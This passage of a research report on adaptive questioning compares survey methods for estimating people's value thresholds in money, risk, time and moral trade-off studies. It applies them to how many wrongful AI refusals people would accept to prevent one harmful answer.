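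In 1988, William Simpson published simulations in which the method of constant stimuli was as efficient as adaptive methods. Watson and Fitzhugh (1990), in *The method of constant stimuli is inefficient*, replied that Simpson's fixed levels always surrounded the threshold, which a real experimenter cannot arrange. In their own simulations, the experimenter's first guess was typically off by 6 decibels. The best fixed list had five levels 4 decibels apart. Narrower lists often missed the threshold, and wider ones wasted more trials. The adaptive method QUEST was about 2.5 to 5 times as efficient as even the best list. R/(4s) gives a factor of between two and three for these settings, but the comparison is only rough because the simulated observers could also answer correctly by guessing. One reason the simulated savings were larger is that the threshold sometimes lay beyond the fixed levels.

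Savings in simulations may not carry over to people. In *The step method*, Simpson (1989) introduced an adaptive procedure that beat constant stimuli in simulations of fewer than 40 trials. When people compared numbers of dots, however, Simpson found no difference in efficiency. Watson and Fitzhugh's assumption of a poor first guess is more realistic for value questions. In Boone and colleagues' cancer questions, for example, many patients' thresholds lay above the range tested.

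The R/(4s) limit relies on the same simplifying assumptions as QUEST: a response curve of known shape and spread, a fixed threshold and independent answers. It also leaves out lapses. With a known lapse rate of 4%, the number of questions needed for s = 1 rises from 16 to about 17 if the questions are ideal, and from 40 to about 48 if they are evenly spread. The increase is larger for evenly spread questions because answers far from the threshold are informative only if they are almost certain to be deliberate.

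### The cost of finding the threshold

The most important idealisation is that every question is placed exactly at the threshold, which would require already knowing the threshold. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, suggest starting from a guess and updating it as answers come in, as adaptive procedures do. The early questions are then less informative than perfectly placed ones.

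The four-question Bayesian session described earlier illustrates the loss. Its questions were about 32, 128, 64 and 32 refusals, when the threshold was 16. Together, they carried 0.54 units of information, compared with 1 unit for four ideal questions and 0.4 for four evenly spread ones. Most of the advantage would have come later, once the questions had settled around 16.

Without noise, finding a position among n levels takes log₂ n questions, or about 3.5 for eleven levels. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, analysed the search for a level whose acceptance rate is close enough to 50% when answers become less reliable near the target. They proved that the number of questions needed in the worst case is about log₂ n divided by the channel capacity, the largest number of bits that one answer can carry.

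Suppose the search only has to find a level with an acceptance rate between 27% and 73%. For s = 1, any level within one doubling of the threshold qualifies. In the worst case, each answer has a 27% chance of being wrong, even far from the threshold. The capacity is then 0.16 bits, and the search takes about 22 questions. The formula is only approximate for a list as short as eleven levels. The respondent in the example would need fewer questions, because someone with a threshold of 16 almost never accepts 1,024 refusals.

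The number of questions an adaptive procedure needs grows with the logarithm of the number of levels, and this growth rate matters more than the exact count. Doubling the number of levels adds one bit to the search, or about six questions even in the worst case, while a fixed list with the same spacing has to double in length. If the refusal scale ran to 20 doublings, a fixed list of evenly spread questions would need 80 answers instead of 40, but an adaptive procedure would need only a few more.

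Karmali, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2015), in *Determining thresholds using adaptive procedures and psychometric fits*, measured how closely practical procedures approach the theoretical limit on efficiency. They studied how well people can tell, in the dark, whether they are turning left or right, and aimed to estimate the spread of the response curve. In simulations, the best three procedures reached 41% to 58% of the limit after 50 trials, and up to 84% after 200. A simulated experimenter who knew the observer's curve in advance came very close to the limit, so most of the shortfall came from having to find the right levels to test.

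Karmali and colleagues also tested eight people for 100 trials with each of two staircases. The staircase aimed at the more informative level reduced the error in the estimated spread by 17%, slightly more than the 12% that the simulations predicted.

Estimating a spread is harder than estimating a threshold, so a study that needs only thresholds would probably lose less efficiency. But the loss could still be large in a short session. At 50% of maximum efficiency, the refusal example would take 32 questions instead of the ideal 16, not far below the 40 in the evenly spread list.

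### Measuring the spread as well

A researcher who also wants to estimate the spread has to ask questions on both sides of the threshold, because questions right at the threshold give no information about the spread. For the logistic curve, Atkinson and Woods calculate the best pair of levels under D-optimality, a widely used criterion that minimises the joint uncertainty about threshold and spread. Half the questions should go to the level with an acceptance rate of 17.6% and half to the level with 82.4%, which lie 1.54 spreads on either side of the threshold. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the same two points for dose-response studies.

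The table applies this to the respondent with a threshold of 16 and a spread of 1. The last row, for the spread alone, comes from the same logistic formula.

| Aim | Best acceptance rates | Wrongful refusals | Information about the threshold, compared with the best question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | 50% | 16 | 100% |
| Threshold and spread | 18% and 82% | 47 and 5 | 58% |
| Spread only | 8% and 92% | 84 and 3 | 31% |

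Measuring both takes more questions, but the researcher also learns how far to trust the estimate. With questions at 5 and 47 refusals, reaching a standard error of half a doubling for the threshold takes 28 questions instead of 16.

These pairs are the best ones only if the researcher has guessed the spread correctly. Atkinson and Woods calculate that if the assumed spread is twice the true one, the questions lie too far out and efficiency falls to 58%, so the study needs 1.7 times as many questions. If the assumed spread is half the true one, efficiency falls only to 75%. The difference grows with larger errors. Efficiency falls to 6% when the assumed spread is four times the true one, but only to 42% when it is a quarter of it. A researcher who has to guess is therefore better off guessing low, which keeps the questions closer together.

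As Atkinson and Woods point out, asking at only two levels also makes it impossible to check the shape of the curve, because a logistic curve can be drawn through any two acceptance rates. A respondent who rejects 47 refusals but would accept 1,000 looks ordinary at 5 and 47. Asking a few questions at other levels reduces efficiency somewhat but can identify such a respondent.

### A population average

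Developers who set one filter for all users may want the average threshold of a population. Adaptive choice saves far fewer questions here, because measuring each person more precisely doesn't reduce the variation between people.

Suppose that n people each answer m questions. Their thresholds vary with variance τ², and a single question measures one person's threshold with error variance v, so m questions leave an error variance of v/m. The variance of the average is then (τ² + v/m)/n. If recruiting a person costs c₀ and each question costs c, the budget is n(c₀ + cm). Multiplying the variance by the budget removes n:

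variance × budget = (τ² + v/m)(c₀ + cm)

The smaller this product, the less the researcher has to spend for a given precision. It is lowest when

m = √(vc₀ / (τ²c))

and its value there is (τ√c₀ + √(vc))².

Survey statisticians use the same calculation to decide how many households to visit in each village. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong applied it to a survey in Laos in *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, where adding a rural village cost $149 and adding a household in a chosen village cost $24. In the refusal example, people correspond to villages and questions to households.

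Let τ = 2, so that a threshold one standard deviation above the average is four times as many refusals. Let recruiting someone cost as much as 15 questions. With s = 1, v is 4s² = 4 for ideal questions and sR = 10 for evenly spread ones. With c as the unit of cost, the lowest products are

- adaptive: (2√15 + √4)² ≈ 95, with about 4 questions per person
- fixed: (2√15 + √10)² ≈ 119, with about 6 questions per person

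Adaptive choice therefore cuts the total cost of estimating the average threshold by 20%, although it would save 60% of the questions needed to find one person's threshold. To estimate the average with a standard error of a quarter of a doubling, the adaptive study needs 80 people with 4 questions each, and the fixed study needs 91 people with 6 questions each. The adaptive study costs as much as 1,520 questions and the fixed study as much as 1,911, with recruitment making up most of the cost in both.

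The exact number of questions per person matters little near the optimum. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives an example from medical trials in which each subject costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10. The total cost is 12,180 with one measurement per subject, 8,640 with three, 8,400 with four (the minimum), and 8,580 with five.

Even the 20% saving is optimistic, because it assumes all four questions fall on each person's threshold. If every session were as informative as the four-question one above, v would be about 7.4 instead of 4, the product would be 111 instead of 95, and the saving would shrink to 7%. That session started with a misleading answer, so typical sessions should be more informative, but four questions leave little room to make up for those used to find the threshold.

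The formula gives a larger saving when recruitment is cheap. If recruiting someone costs no more than asking one question, the products are 16 and 27, a saving of 40%. But the best adaptive design then asks each person a single question, which would have to fall on their threshold even though the researcher knows nothing about it and has no earlier answers from them to adapt to.

Such designs are not unusual. In *Optimizing cost-efficiency in mean exposure assessment*, Mathiassen and Bolin (2011) compared 225 combinations of costs and variation for studies of exposure at work. In many of them, the best plan was to measure as many people as possible once each. Repeated measurements were worthwhile mainly when recruitment was expensive and exposure varied little between people compared with how much it varied within each person. They also allowed for costs that do not rise in proportion to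 sample size, since the last recruits may take more persuading than the first. Rising recruitment costs would favour asking each person more questions, which would give adaptive choice more opportunity to save questions.

The theoretical saving from adaptive choice also grows as people's thresholds become more alike, approaching 60% as τ approaches zero. But if everyone has nearly the same threshold, a small pilot study can find it, and a fixed list of questions placed around it would then work almost as well as adaptive questions.

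The calculation also assumes that errors average out across people, but bias does not average out. For example, after only a few questions, a bell-shaped prior still pulls every estimate towards its centre, however many people are recruited. A researcher can avoid this by analysing all the answers together in one statistical model instead of averaging separate estimates. Such a model also works for people who accept every level they are asked about, whose separate estimates would have no upper limit.

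A developer who wants to know how many people have very high or very low thresholds may need more than an average. Errors in individual estimates make the population look more varied than it is. In the example, the true standard deviation is 2 doublings, but the individual estimates would have a standard deviation of 2.24 with four ideal questions per person and 2.38 with six evenly spread ones. A filter that adjusts to each user needs accurate individual thresholds, so the relevant limit is again R/(4s).

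## How well do adaptive procedures measure preferences about money, risk and time?

Researchers have tested adaptive questioning on several thousand people by asking them to choose between sums of money. Someone due to receive $800 in a year might prefer $700 today but not $100. Their value threshold is the sum in between at which their choice switches.

### Delay discounting

People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* describes this with a common formula, the hyperbola:

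V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the amount, D is the delay, V is what the delayed amount is worth to the person today, and k is their discount rate. If k is 0.01 per day, $800 is worth about $748 today when it arrives in a week, $615 in a month, $172 in a year and $21 in ten years. This one number, k, therefore sets the threshold for every delay. The probability of choosing to wait follows the same logistic response curve as in the refusal example. A second number, β, describes how consistently the person chooses. It is the inverse of the spread s, which is in dollars here.

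The study compared a Bayesian adaptive procedure with a staircase. Every question offered $800 later or a smaller sum immediately, and each session had 42 questions. The Bayesian procedure chose the delay and immediate sum that were expected to give the most information about k and β. The staircase asked six questions at each of seven delays, from one week to ten years. For each delay, it started with an immediate sum of $400, then changed it by $200, $100, $50, $25 and $12.50 in turn, lowering it when the participant took the immediate sum and raising it when they chose to wait.

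Because the steps halve every time, this staircase is a form of bisection and has the same weakness. If the person with k = 0.01, whose threshold at one year is $172, carelessly turns down $400 on the first question, the later offers never fall below $412.50.

The participants were 58 students, 35 patients in treatment for addiction and 808 online workers. The students completed two sessions with each method on each of two visits, about a month apart, and the patients completed two sessions with each method on a single visit. The online workers completed two adaptive sessions of 20 questions each. The researchers measured test–retest reliability with the concordance correlation between each person's two estimates of log k, which equals 1 only if the two estimates match for every person.

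| Group | Questions to reach 0.9 reliability (adaptive / staircase) | Highest reliability (adaptive / staircase) | Standard deviation of log k (adaptive / staircase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, visit 1 | 7 / not within 42 | 0.961 / 0.903 | 0.122 / 0.413 |
| Students, visit 2 | 6 / 39 | 0.982 / 0.946 | 0.098 / 0.537 |
| Patients | 11 / 27 | 0.973 / 0.892 | 0.073 / 0.371 |
| Online workers | 11 / – | 0.965 / – | 0.339 / – |

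The last column shows how much uncertainty remained in the fitted model's estimate of each person's discount rate, k, at the end of a session. On the students' first visit, one standard deviation was a factor of 1.13 in k with the adaptive procedure and 1.5 with the staircase.

Agreement between the two visits was lower. With the adaptive procedure, it reached about 0.8 within ten questions and barely rose over the other 32. Most of the remaining disagreement therefore probably came from changes in the students over the month, which extra questions can't remove. With the staircase, agreement varied more and stayed below 0.8. An older questionnaire with 27 fixed questions had reached correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 among students after both five and 57 weeks. Over a month or more, then, choosing questions adaptively seems to reduce the number needed without making the results much more stable.

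The prior was also too narrow for some patients. The researchers first capped k at 0.1, at which a reward loses half its value after ten units of time, and some patients' estimates reached this limit. After 15 patients, the researchers raised the cap to 1, and nobody reached it. Addiction often goes with steep discounting, and the first cap hid differences among the patients who discounted most steeply. This problem did not show up in the reliability figures, because a patient whose estimate hits the cap in both sessions appears perfectly consistent. Excluding these patients made little difference to the results.

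### How large is the advantage?

*Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* concludes that the adaptive procedure was three to five times as precise as the staircase and three to eight times as efficient. Both figures probably overstate the advantage.

The precision figure relies on the model's estimate of its uncertainty, which is correct only if people follow the hyperbola and the logistic curve. Comparing the two sessions within a visit is a check that depends less on the model. If the reliability between sessions is r, the share of variation in the estimates due to errors is 1 − r. On the students' first visit, that share was 3.9% with the adaptive procedure and 9.7% with the staircase. If discount rates varied equally between people under both methods, the staircase's errors had 2.5 times the variance of the adaptive procedure's, or 1.6 times the standard deviation.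 The table compares this measure with the model's own.

| Group | Staircase error relative to adaptive error, according to the model | According to repeated sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Students, visit 1 | 3.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Students, visit 2 | 5.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Patients | 5.1 times | 2.0 times |

The number of questions needed grows with the square of the precision, so the repeated sessions suggest that the staircase would need about 2.5 to 4 times as many questions to match the adaptive procedure's precision. The model's figures imply that it would need 11 to 30 times as many.

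The published question counts are also doubtful. The staircase reportedly never reached a reliability of 0.9 on the students' first visit, but its highest reliability there is given as 0.903. For the patients, it reportedly reached 0.9 after 27 questions, but its highest reliability was 0.892. The counts also depend heavily on the target reliability. To reach 0.8 on the first visit, the adaptive procedure needed 2 questions and the staircase needed 24. To reach 0.95, the adaptive procedure needed 24 questions, and the staircase never reached it.

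Two questions cannot measure a discount rate precisely. If the procedure always asks the same question after the same answers, two answers lead to at most four different estimates. A reliability of 0.8 then mainly shows that most people gave the same two answers both times they were tested. The researchers advise caution about results from so few questions.

The refusal example shows that a procedure can be reliable without being accurate. Suppose a group's thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 32 refusals and a standard deviation of two doublings, and everyone has a small spread of 0.25. Each person answers one question, set at 32 refusals. The best estimate is then 94 refusals for everyone who accepts and 11 for everyone who rejects. Most people would give the same answer on another day, so the reliability is 0.81. But the typical error is 1.3 doublings, a factor of about 2.4.

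Reliability also depends on how much people differ. For a reliability of 0.9, the error variance must be no more than a ninth of the variance between people. With s = 1, this takes nine ideal questions if thresholds have a standard deviation of two doublings, but 36 if the standard deviation is one. A procedure can therefore look four times as efficient only because its participants' thresholds varied more.

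Both sessions start from the same prior, which pulls a person's two estimates towards the same value. This can raise reliability because the pull is strongest for people who answer inconsistently, whose two estimates would otherwise disagree most. It doesn't always do so, because the prior also makes different people's estimates more alike.

The staircase was also a weak standard of comparison. It treats every delay as a separate problem, so after 12 questions it has covered only two of the seven. The Bayesian procedure assumes the hyperbola, so an answer about one delay also informs the thresholds at all the others. Part of the saving therefore comes from the formula rather than the choice of questions. The staircase needs more questions, but it provides seven separate thresholds, which can be used to check whether the hyperbola fits at all. A developer who asked about wrongful refusals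 for seven kinds of harm would face the same trade-off, because without a formula that links the thresholds, each kind of harm needs its own search.

The two methods also disagreed more than random error can easily explain. Their estimates correlated at 0.73 to 0.90, although the errors estimated from repeated sessions would allow correlations of about 0.93 to 0.96. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to noise in the staircase. The hyperbola may also fit some delays better than others, in which case methods that concentrate on different delays will give different values of k.

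Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to value questions. The main results exclude participants whose estimates were unusually uncertain, including 71 of the 808 online workers. Excluding them makes any method look better, but a developer who wants to know what the public values can't ignore everyone who is unsure. The rewards were also hypothetical, so participants lost no money by answering carelessly. This matters less here, since a question about wrongful refusals would be hypothetical too.

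### Risk and losses: DOSE

DOSE (Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation) applies the same Bayesian approach to risk and losses. In *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (2018), Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues used it to survey 2,000 US adults, whose choices affected how much they earned. In one module, participants answered ten questions, each a choice between a 50:50 gamble and a sure amount. In another, they answered ten questions about smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones.

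DOSE assumes that a gain of x dollars has the value x^ρ and a loss of x dollars has the value −λx^ρ. A person with ρ below 1 is risk averse when only gains are at stake. The weight of a loss relative to an equal gain is λ, so a person is loss averse if λ is above 1 and loss tolerant if it is below 1. A third number, µ, measures consistency in the same way as β.

Each value of λ corresponds to a value threshold. For example, people might be offered a coin toss that wins $10 or loses some other amount, which they can decline. If ρ = 1, someone with λ = 2 accepts any loss below $5, and someone with λ = 0.8 accepts any loss below $12.50. Other values of ρ change these amounts, but only people with λ below 1 accept a loss larger than the gain.

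Chapman and colleagues tested DOSE on 10,000 simulated participants whose true parameters they knew. They compared it with price lists and with a menu from which participants pick one of six lotteries. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value.

| Method | Loss aversion | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| DOSE, 20 questions | 15% | 15% |
| DOSE, 10 questions | 21% | 21% |
| Price lists | 36% | 37% |
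| Lottery menu | – | 35% |

*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, a 2024 working paper, describes DOSE as about twice as accurate as established methods in simulations. In the 2018 simulations, DOSE reached that accuracy with 20 questions. With ten questions, the number in each survey module, its error was a little over 40% smaller than with price lists, but it lost its advantage for extremely inconsistent participants.

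The simulated participants followed the model that DOSE assumes, which favours the method. When Chapman and colleagues had DOSE choose its questions using a different utility formula, the rank correlation between estimated and true risk aversion fell only from 0.79 to 0.75, so the choice of formula seems to matter little. But these simulated participants still had fixed preferences and made the kind of errors that DOSE assumes.

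A second test used real answers from 120 students, who had each answered the same 140 questions about lotteries in earlier experiments. The researchers let DOSE pick from these questions and gave it each student's recorded answers. After 20 questions, its estimates differed by about 12% from those based on all 140, compared with 21–22% when the questions came in random order. With random ordering, it took 45 questions for loss aversion and 55 for risk aversion to match DOSE's accuracy after 20.

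This saving, a factor of about 2.3 to 2.8, is probably the cleanest estimate of what choosing questions adaptively contributes. Both orders used the same people, answers and statistical model, so only the choice of questions differed. The saving is close to the factor of 2.5 calculated for the refusal example with a spread of 1. However, the students never took part in an adaptive session, so the test leaves out any effect of facing one difficult choice after another.

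In the survey itself, 1,465 people answered again six months later. DOSE estimates from the two occasions had correlations of 0.40 for loss aversion, 0.45 for risk aversion and 0.47 for patience. For price lists in the same survey, the correlations were only 0.26 and 0.29 for risk aversion, and 0.20 and 0.28 for patience. Each price-list estimate came from a single switching row, whereas DOSE combined at least ten answers with a prior. The comparison is therefore better evidence for DOSE as a package than for its choice of questions. Longer questioning does not explain DOSE's advantage, since its lottery module took a median of 115 seconds and the first price list took 259, including instructions.

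DOSE also provides an estimate for everyone. Measuring loss aversion with price lists takes two lists, and some people's answers to them contradict each other. In a related survey, this left 37% of participants without an estimate. The price lists produced estimates for 70% of people in the top quarter for cognitive ability but only 50% in the bottom quarter, so the missing people were not a random sample. However, DOSE gives even someone who clicked at random a number that looks like any other, so researchers should report the uncertainty of each estimate.

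Consistency was harder to measure than preferences. The consistency parameter µ had a six-month correlation of only 0.22, and in the discounting study β was also much less reliable than k. Short adaptive sessions evidently measure a threshold better than the spread around it.

### Are half of Americans loss tolerant?

The 2018 survey put 53% of US adults in the loss-tolerant group and the median λ at 0.98, whereas economists had usually assumed a value of about 2. A result this surprising could be an artifact of the method, so checking it is a useful test of how far to trust DOSE.

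*Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) repeated the measurement with new samples. In three measurements, 57%, 47% and 55% of the general population were loss tolerant, compared with 32%, 22% and 16% of students in the corresponding measurements. Eleven earlier studies, mostly in laboratories, had found an average of 33%. DOSE, like other methods, found that most students were loss averse, so the procedure is unlikely to have caused the high figures for the public.

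The prior can't explain it either. The 2018 prior made all values of λ from 0 to 4.6 equally likely. This gave loss tolerance a probability of only 22% and put the average λ at 2.3, so the prior pulled estimates towards loss aversion.

The exact share of loss-tolerant people depends on the model. In the 2018 survey, it was between 46% and 53% under three utility formulas. It varies because many people have a λ close to 1, so a small shift in the estimates can move them above or below 1.

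One check uses a single question and no model. Chapman and colleagues offered people a coin toss that would win them $10 or lose them $12. Of 1,000 people in a representative sample, 60% accepted, compared with 28% of students. Economists' predictions were close for students (31%) but much too low for the general public (30%).

Random clicking would produce an acceptance rate of 50%, so it cannot explain the 60% rate. A general taste for gambling does not explain it either, because only 39% of the representative sample chose an even chance of $15 or nothing over a certain $5.90, even though the gamble was worth $7.50 on average.

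Earlier studies may have missed loss tolerance because of the questions they asked. One large survey of a general population used 56 lotteries, none of which lost money on average, so respondents never had the chance to accept such a gamble. DOSE offers increasingly unfavourable lotteries to people who keep accepting them.

The evidence supports the claim that about half of Americans are loss tolerant when the stakes are small, but this may not extend to large losses or to people's own savings. In the 2018 survey, participants received points worth about $10 before the lottery questions, and no single loss could exceed that amount. People may treat such money as a windfall. Chapman and colleagues tested a model in which participants counted the gift when judging gains and losses, and it predicted only 48% of choices correctly, compared with 88% for their main model. That makes one version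 of the windfall explanation unlikely, but it does not replace a test with higher stakes. Participants could also, in theory, have given false answers early on to get better offers later.

### Predicting answers to other questions

A stricter test is whether the estimates predict answers to a different kind of question. Toubia, Johnson and colleagues ran this test on an adaptive method called DEEP in *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*. DEEP chooses the question that should most reduce the joint uncertainty about a person's parameters. After the survey, it estimates everyone's parameters together, so each person's estimate also draws on what is typical of the group.

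More than 500 online participants first answered eight questions by naming an exact sum, either the most they would pay for a gamble or the amount that would make an early and a late payment equally attractive. They then answered questions from either DEEP or a set of price lists, assigned at random. The researchers used these later answers to predict the sums each person had named.

| | Risk: DEEP | Risk: price lists | Time: DEEP | Time: price lists |
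|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices presented | 16 | 35 | 20 | 75 |
| Median prediction error | $8.40 | $12.83 | $17.31 | $17.43 |
| Average minutes | 2.95 | 3.26 | 2.42 | 4.04 |

For risk, DEEP predicted the sums more accurately in about the same time. For time preferences, it was no more accurate than the price lists but took 40% less time.

A difference in the analysis may explain why DEEP was more accurate only for risk. In the risk comparison, the price-list parameters came directly from each person's three switching points, without information from the rest of the group, which produced some extreme estimates. In the time comparison, Toubia and colleagues analysed both sets of answers with the same group model and found no difference in accuracy. Some or all of DEEP's advantage for risk may therefore come from the statistical model, which would work equally well with fixed questions. The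 time comparison still favours adaptive choice, because DEEP matched the accuracy of 75 choices with 20.

Better estimates can also reveal differences that a noisier method misses. In a survey of 244 homeowners, DEEP's estimates showed steeper discounting among people who owed more on their mortgage than their home was worth. A standard method in the same survey showed no difference.

Adaptive questioning saves less time than the reduction in choices suggests. DEEP presented 73% fewer choices about time preferences than the price lists did, but the session was only 40% shorter. Each adaptive choice took about seven seconds, compared with three for each row of a price list. Neighbouring rows differ in a single number, and one decision can settle several of them. A researcher comparing the two methods should measure accuracy per minute as well as per question.

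## Do people have moral thresholds that can be measured?

Adaptive procedures assume that acceptance changes in only one direction as the quantity rises, and that the point where a person switches answers lies within the range tested. Money questions usually meet both conditions, since almost anyone who turns down $100 will take a large enough sum. Moral questions may not, because some people hold that an act is wrong whatever the numbers, and others judge the same numbers differently in a different situation. The evidence suggests that most people trade one moral harm against another, and do so consistently within a session. But their switching point depends heavily on the details of the question, and a minority never switch within the ranges researchers have tested.

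### Threshold deontology

Moral philosophers distinguish several positions on harming one person to save others. A consequentialist judges an act by its outcome, so killing one person is permissible if it saves two. An absolutist deontologist believes that people's rights forbid killing them, however many others it would save. Threshold deontology lies between these views. It holds that rights forbid harming someone until enough is at stake, after which the harm becomes permissible. Its defenders often set the threshold at a catastrophe, such as the loss of a whole city, but the theory does not specify a number.

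A consequentialist accepts killing one person if it saves more than one life, a threshold deontologist accepts it only above some higher number, and an absolutist never accepts it. Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues point out in *Trolley Problems Reimagined* that researchers have mostly asked about killing one person to save five, which cannot separate these positions. Someone who says yes could be a consequentialist or have a threshold of three, and someone who says no could be an absolutist or have a threshold of ten.

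### Varying the numbers and the odds

*Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that varied the number of lives at stake. In two of them, a man can save people from a terrorist attack, but only through a plan that kills bystanders. In the other three, he can destroy a stray missile heading for a house, but the explosion will kill people in a field below. Participants rated, from −5 to 5, whether he should act, and the researchers counted any rating above zero as being in favour.

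| Story | Participants | What varied | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attack | 110 | Lives saved per death: 1.01, 2, 100 | 27%, 48%, 80% |
| Terrorist attack, two saved per death | 135 | Deaths: 1, 10, 100 | 49%, 48%, 59% |
| Missile, two saved per death | 129 | Deaths: 1, 10, 100 | 80%, 80%, 77% |
| Missile, deaths sometimes uncertain | 616 | Lives saved per expected death: 1.25, 2, 5 | 72%, 74%, 88% |
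| Missile, rescue sometimes uncertain | 603 | Expected lives saved per death: 1.25, 2, 5 | 53%, 68%, 71% |

Each participant rated only one scenario, so the five experiments show how a group's approval changes but don't measure any individual's threshold. They still rule out the possibility that everyone is either a consequentialist or an absolutist, because approval would then be the same at every ratio above one. Approval rose from 27% to 80%, so roughly half of people like these participants would reject the plan at the lowest ratio but favour it at the highest. With 30 people or fewer per scenario, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%.

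A group curve also cannot show how sharply individuals switch. The curve could look the same whether people had precise but different thresholds or all shared one threshold but answered inconsistently over a wide range around it. Adaptive questioning would save many questions in the first case and hardly any in the second.

Approval followed the ratio of lives saved to lives lost. Killing 100 people to save 200 was not significantly more popular than killing one to save two, even though the net gain is 100 lives instead of one. These experiments were too small to detect a modest effect. Still, the result supports asking, as in the refusal example, how many wrongful refusals someone would accept per harmful answer prevented, since the totals seem to matter less than the ratio.

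Uncertainty about whether acting would kill anyone made little difference. To save five people, 92% favoured taking a 1% chance of killing 100, and 86% favoured killing one for certain. Uncertainty about whether the people in danger would die without action mattered much more. When acting was certain to kill one person, 93% favoured it if the missile was certain to kill five people, but only 44% did if the missile had a 1% chance of killing 500. A researcher who varies the stakes therefore has to hold the probabilities fixed, or acceptance may fall as the number of people in danger rises. A question about refusals should likewise specify how likely the blocked answer was to cause harm.

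### The same numbers, different thresholds

In the terrorist story, 49% of participants favoured killing one person to save two, compared with 80% in the missile story. Ryazanov and colleagues link the gap to the missile story's concrete detail. But the plan against the terrorists also requires the bystander's death, while the people in the field die as a side effect, and many moral theories treat intended harm as harder to justify. The typical threshold was about two lives saved per death in the terrorist story and below 1.25 in the missile story, where 64% and 72% of participants in two experiments favoured killing four people to save five.

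The format of the question also affects the measured threshold. *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 395 people. In the scenario, a man can save two people by raising the risk of death for four bystanders. The first plan raises the risk from 0% to X, and the second raises it from X to 100%. Someone who counted only expected deaths would find the plans equally good at X = 50%. When participants rated a single plan, the average ratings were about equal at X = 75%. When they compared both plans side by side, they preferred the first at 75% and 85%, and had no significant preference at 95%, where the first plan adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second adds 0.2.

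These balance points are group averages, and each participant saw only one of four values of X. In the side-by-side comparison, participants on average favoured the first plan at every value, so the true balance point may lie above 95%. Rating the first plan beforehand also made participants favour it more strongly in the comparison.

Nelkin and colleagues argue that single ratings and comparisons need not conflict, because the alternative in a single rating is doing nothing, while in a comparison it is another harmful plan. A threshold question should therefore offer the alternative that the decision-maker faces. A developer who has to choose between two filters should ask people to compare them, not to approve or reject one.

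### When people prefer a compromise

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues asked each person many questions, so their results describe individuals as well as groups. They gave 1,745 US adults a dilemma in which a country is certain to win a war but can end it sooner by bombing enemy civilians. Each scenario offered two to seven combinations of deaths. In one with 6 million soldiers at risk, participants could sacrifice 0, 1, 2 or 3 million civilians, in which case 6, 4, 2 or 0 million soldiers would die, respectively.

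Across the 21 scenarios, the number of soldiers saved for each civilian sacrificed ranged from 1.17 to 7. Everyone answered the whole set twice, once in a baseline version where the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts, and once in a version where either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

In the baseline version, 64% of participants chose an intermediate option at least once. Another 17% always sacrificed enough civilians to save every soldier, 14% always spared every civilian, and 6% switched between these extremes. Only the last group's choices fit a simple threshold, because they were all-or-nothing and changed from one scenario to another.

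People who compromise might just be choosing haphazardly. Guzmán and colleagues checked this with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which economists use to test whether a series of choices could come from one stable ranking. Suppose someone makes these three choices:

- spare 2 million civilians and save 2 million soldiers, when sparing 1 million and saving 4 million was possible
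- spare 1 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers, when sparing none and saving 7 million was possible
- spare no civilians and save 7 million soldiers, when sparing 2 million and saving 3 million was possible.

The first choice ranks 2-and-2 above 1-and-4, and so also above 1-and-3, which saves fewer soldiers. The second ranks 1-and-3 above 0-and-7. The third ranks 0-and-7 above 2-and-3, which is clearly better than 2-and-2. The ranking is therefore circular, and this circle alone counts as 15 violations. The maximum for all 21 scenarios is 152. The table compares participants in the baseline version with simulated ones.

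| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: consistent apart from one random mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: each answer drawn at random from participants' answers to that scenario | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: random choices | about 0% | 1% | 61 |

Anyone who always picks the same extreme passes automatically, so only the results from people who compromised are informative. Those results are good evidence that most of them weighed the two harms in a stable way, at least during a session of about 15 minutes.

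A procedure that offers only "accept" and "reject" cannot record a compromise. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average choices, which for the baseline version is very close to

rightness = √(0.61c) + √(0.39s)

where c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved. Someone with these preferences who had to choose between sparing all the civilians and saving all the soldiers would switch at 0.61/0.39, or about 1.6 soldiers per civilian. In the scenario with 6 million soldiers and 3 million civilians, the ratio is 2, so this person would agree to sacrifice all 3 million. If they could choose any number, however, they would sacrifice only about 1.7 million. Their "accept" means that they prefer one extreme to the other, not that they want either.

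The exchange rate, and therefore this person's threshold, also depends on how many of each group survive. According to the formula, one more civilian is worth 1.25 soldiers when equal numbers of each survive, and 2.5 soldiers when four times as many soldiers survive as civilians. Similarly, someone might accept 64 wrongful refusals to prevent one more harmful answer when the assistant rarely refuses, but only 16 when it already refuses a tenth of all requests. The question should therefore describe how strict the filter already is, and the researcher should ask it at two or three levels of strictness.

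### How people explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 US adults about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and their number of dependents. A sample of 20 is too small to show how common each way of reasoning is, but the interviews revealed reasoning that the choices alone would not have shown.

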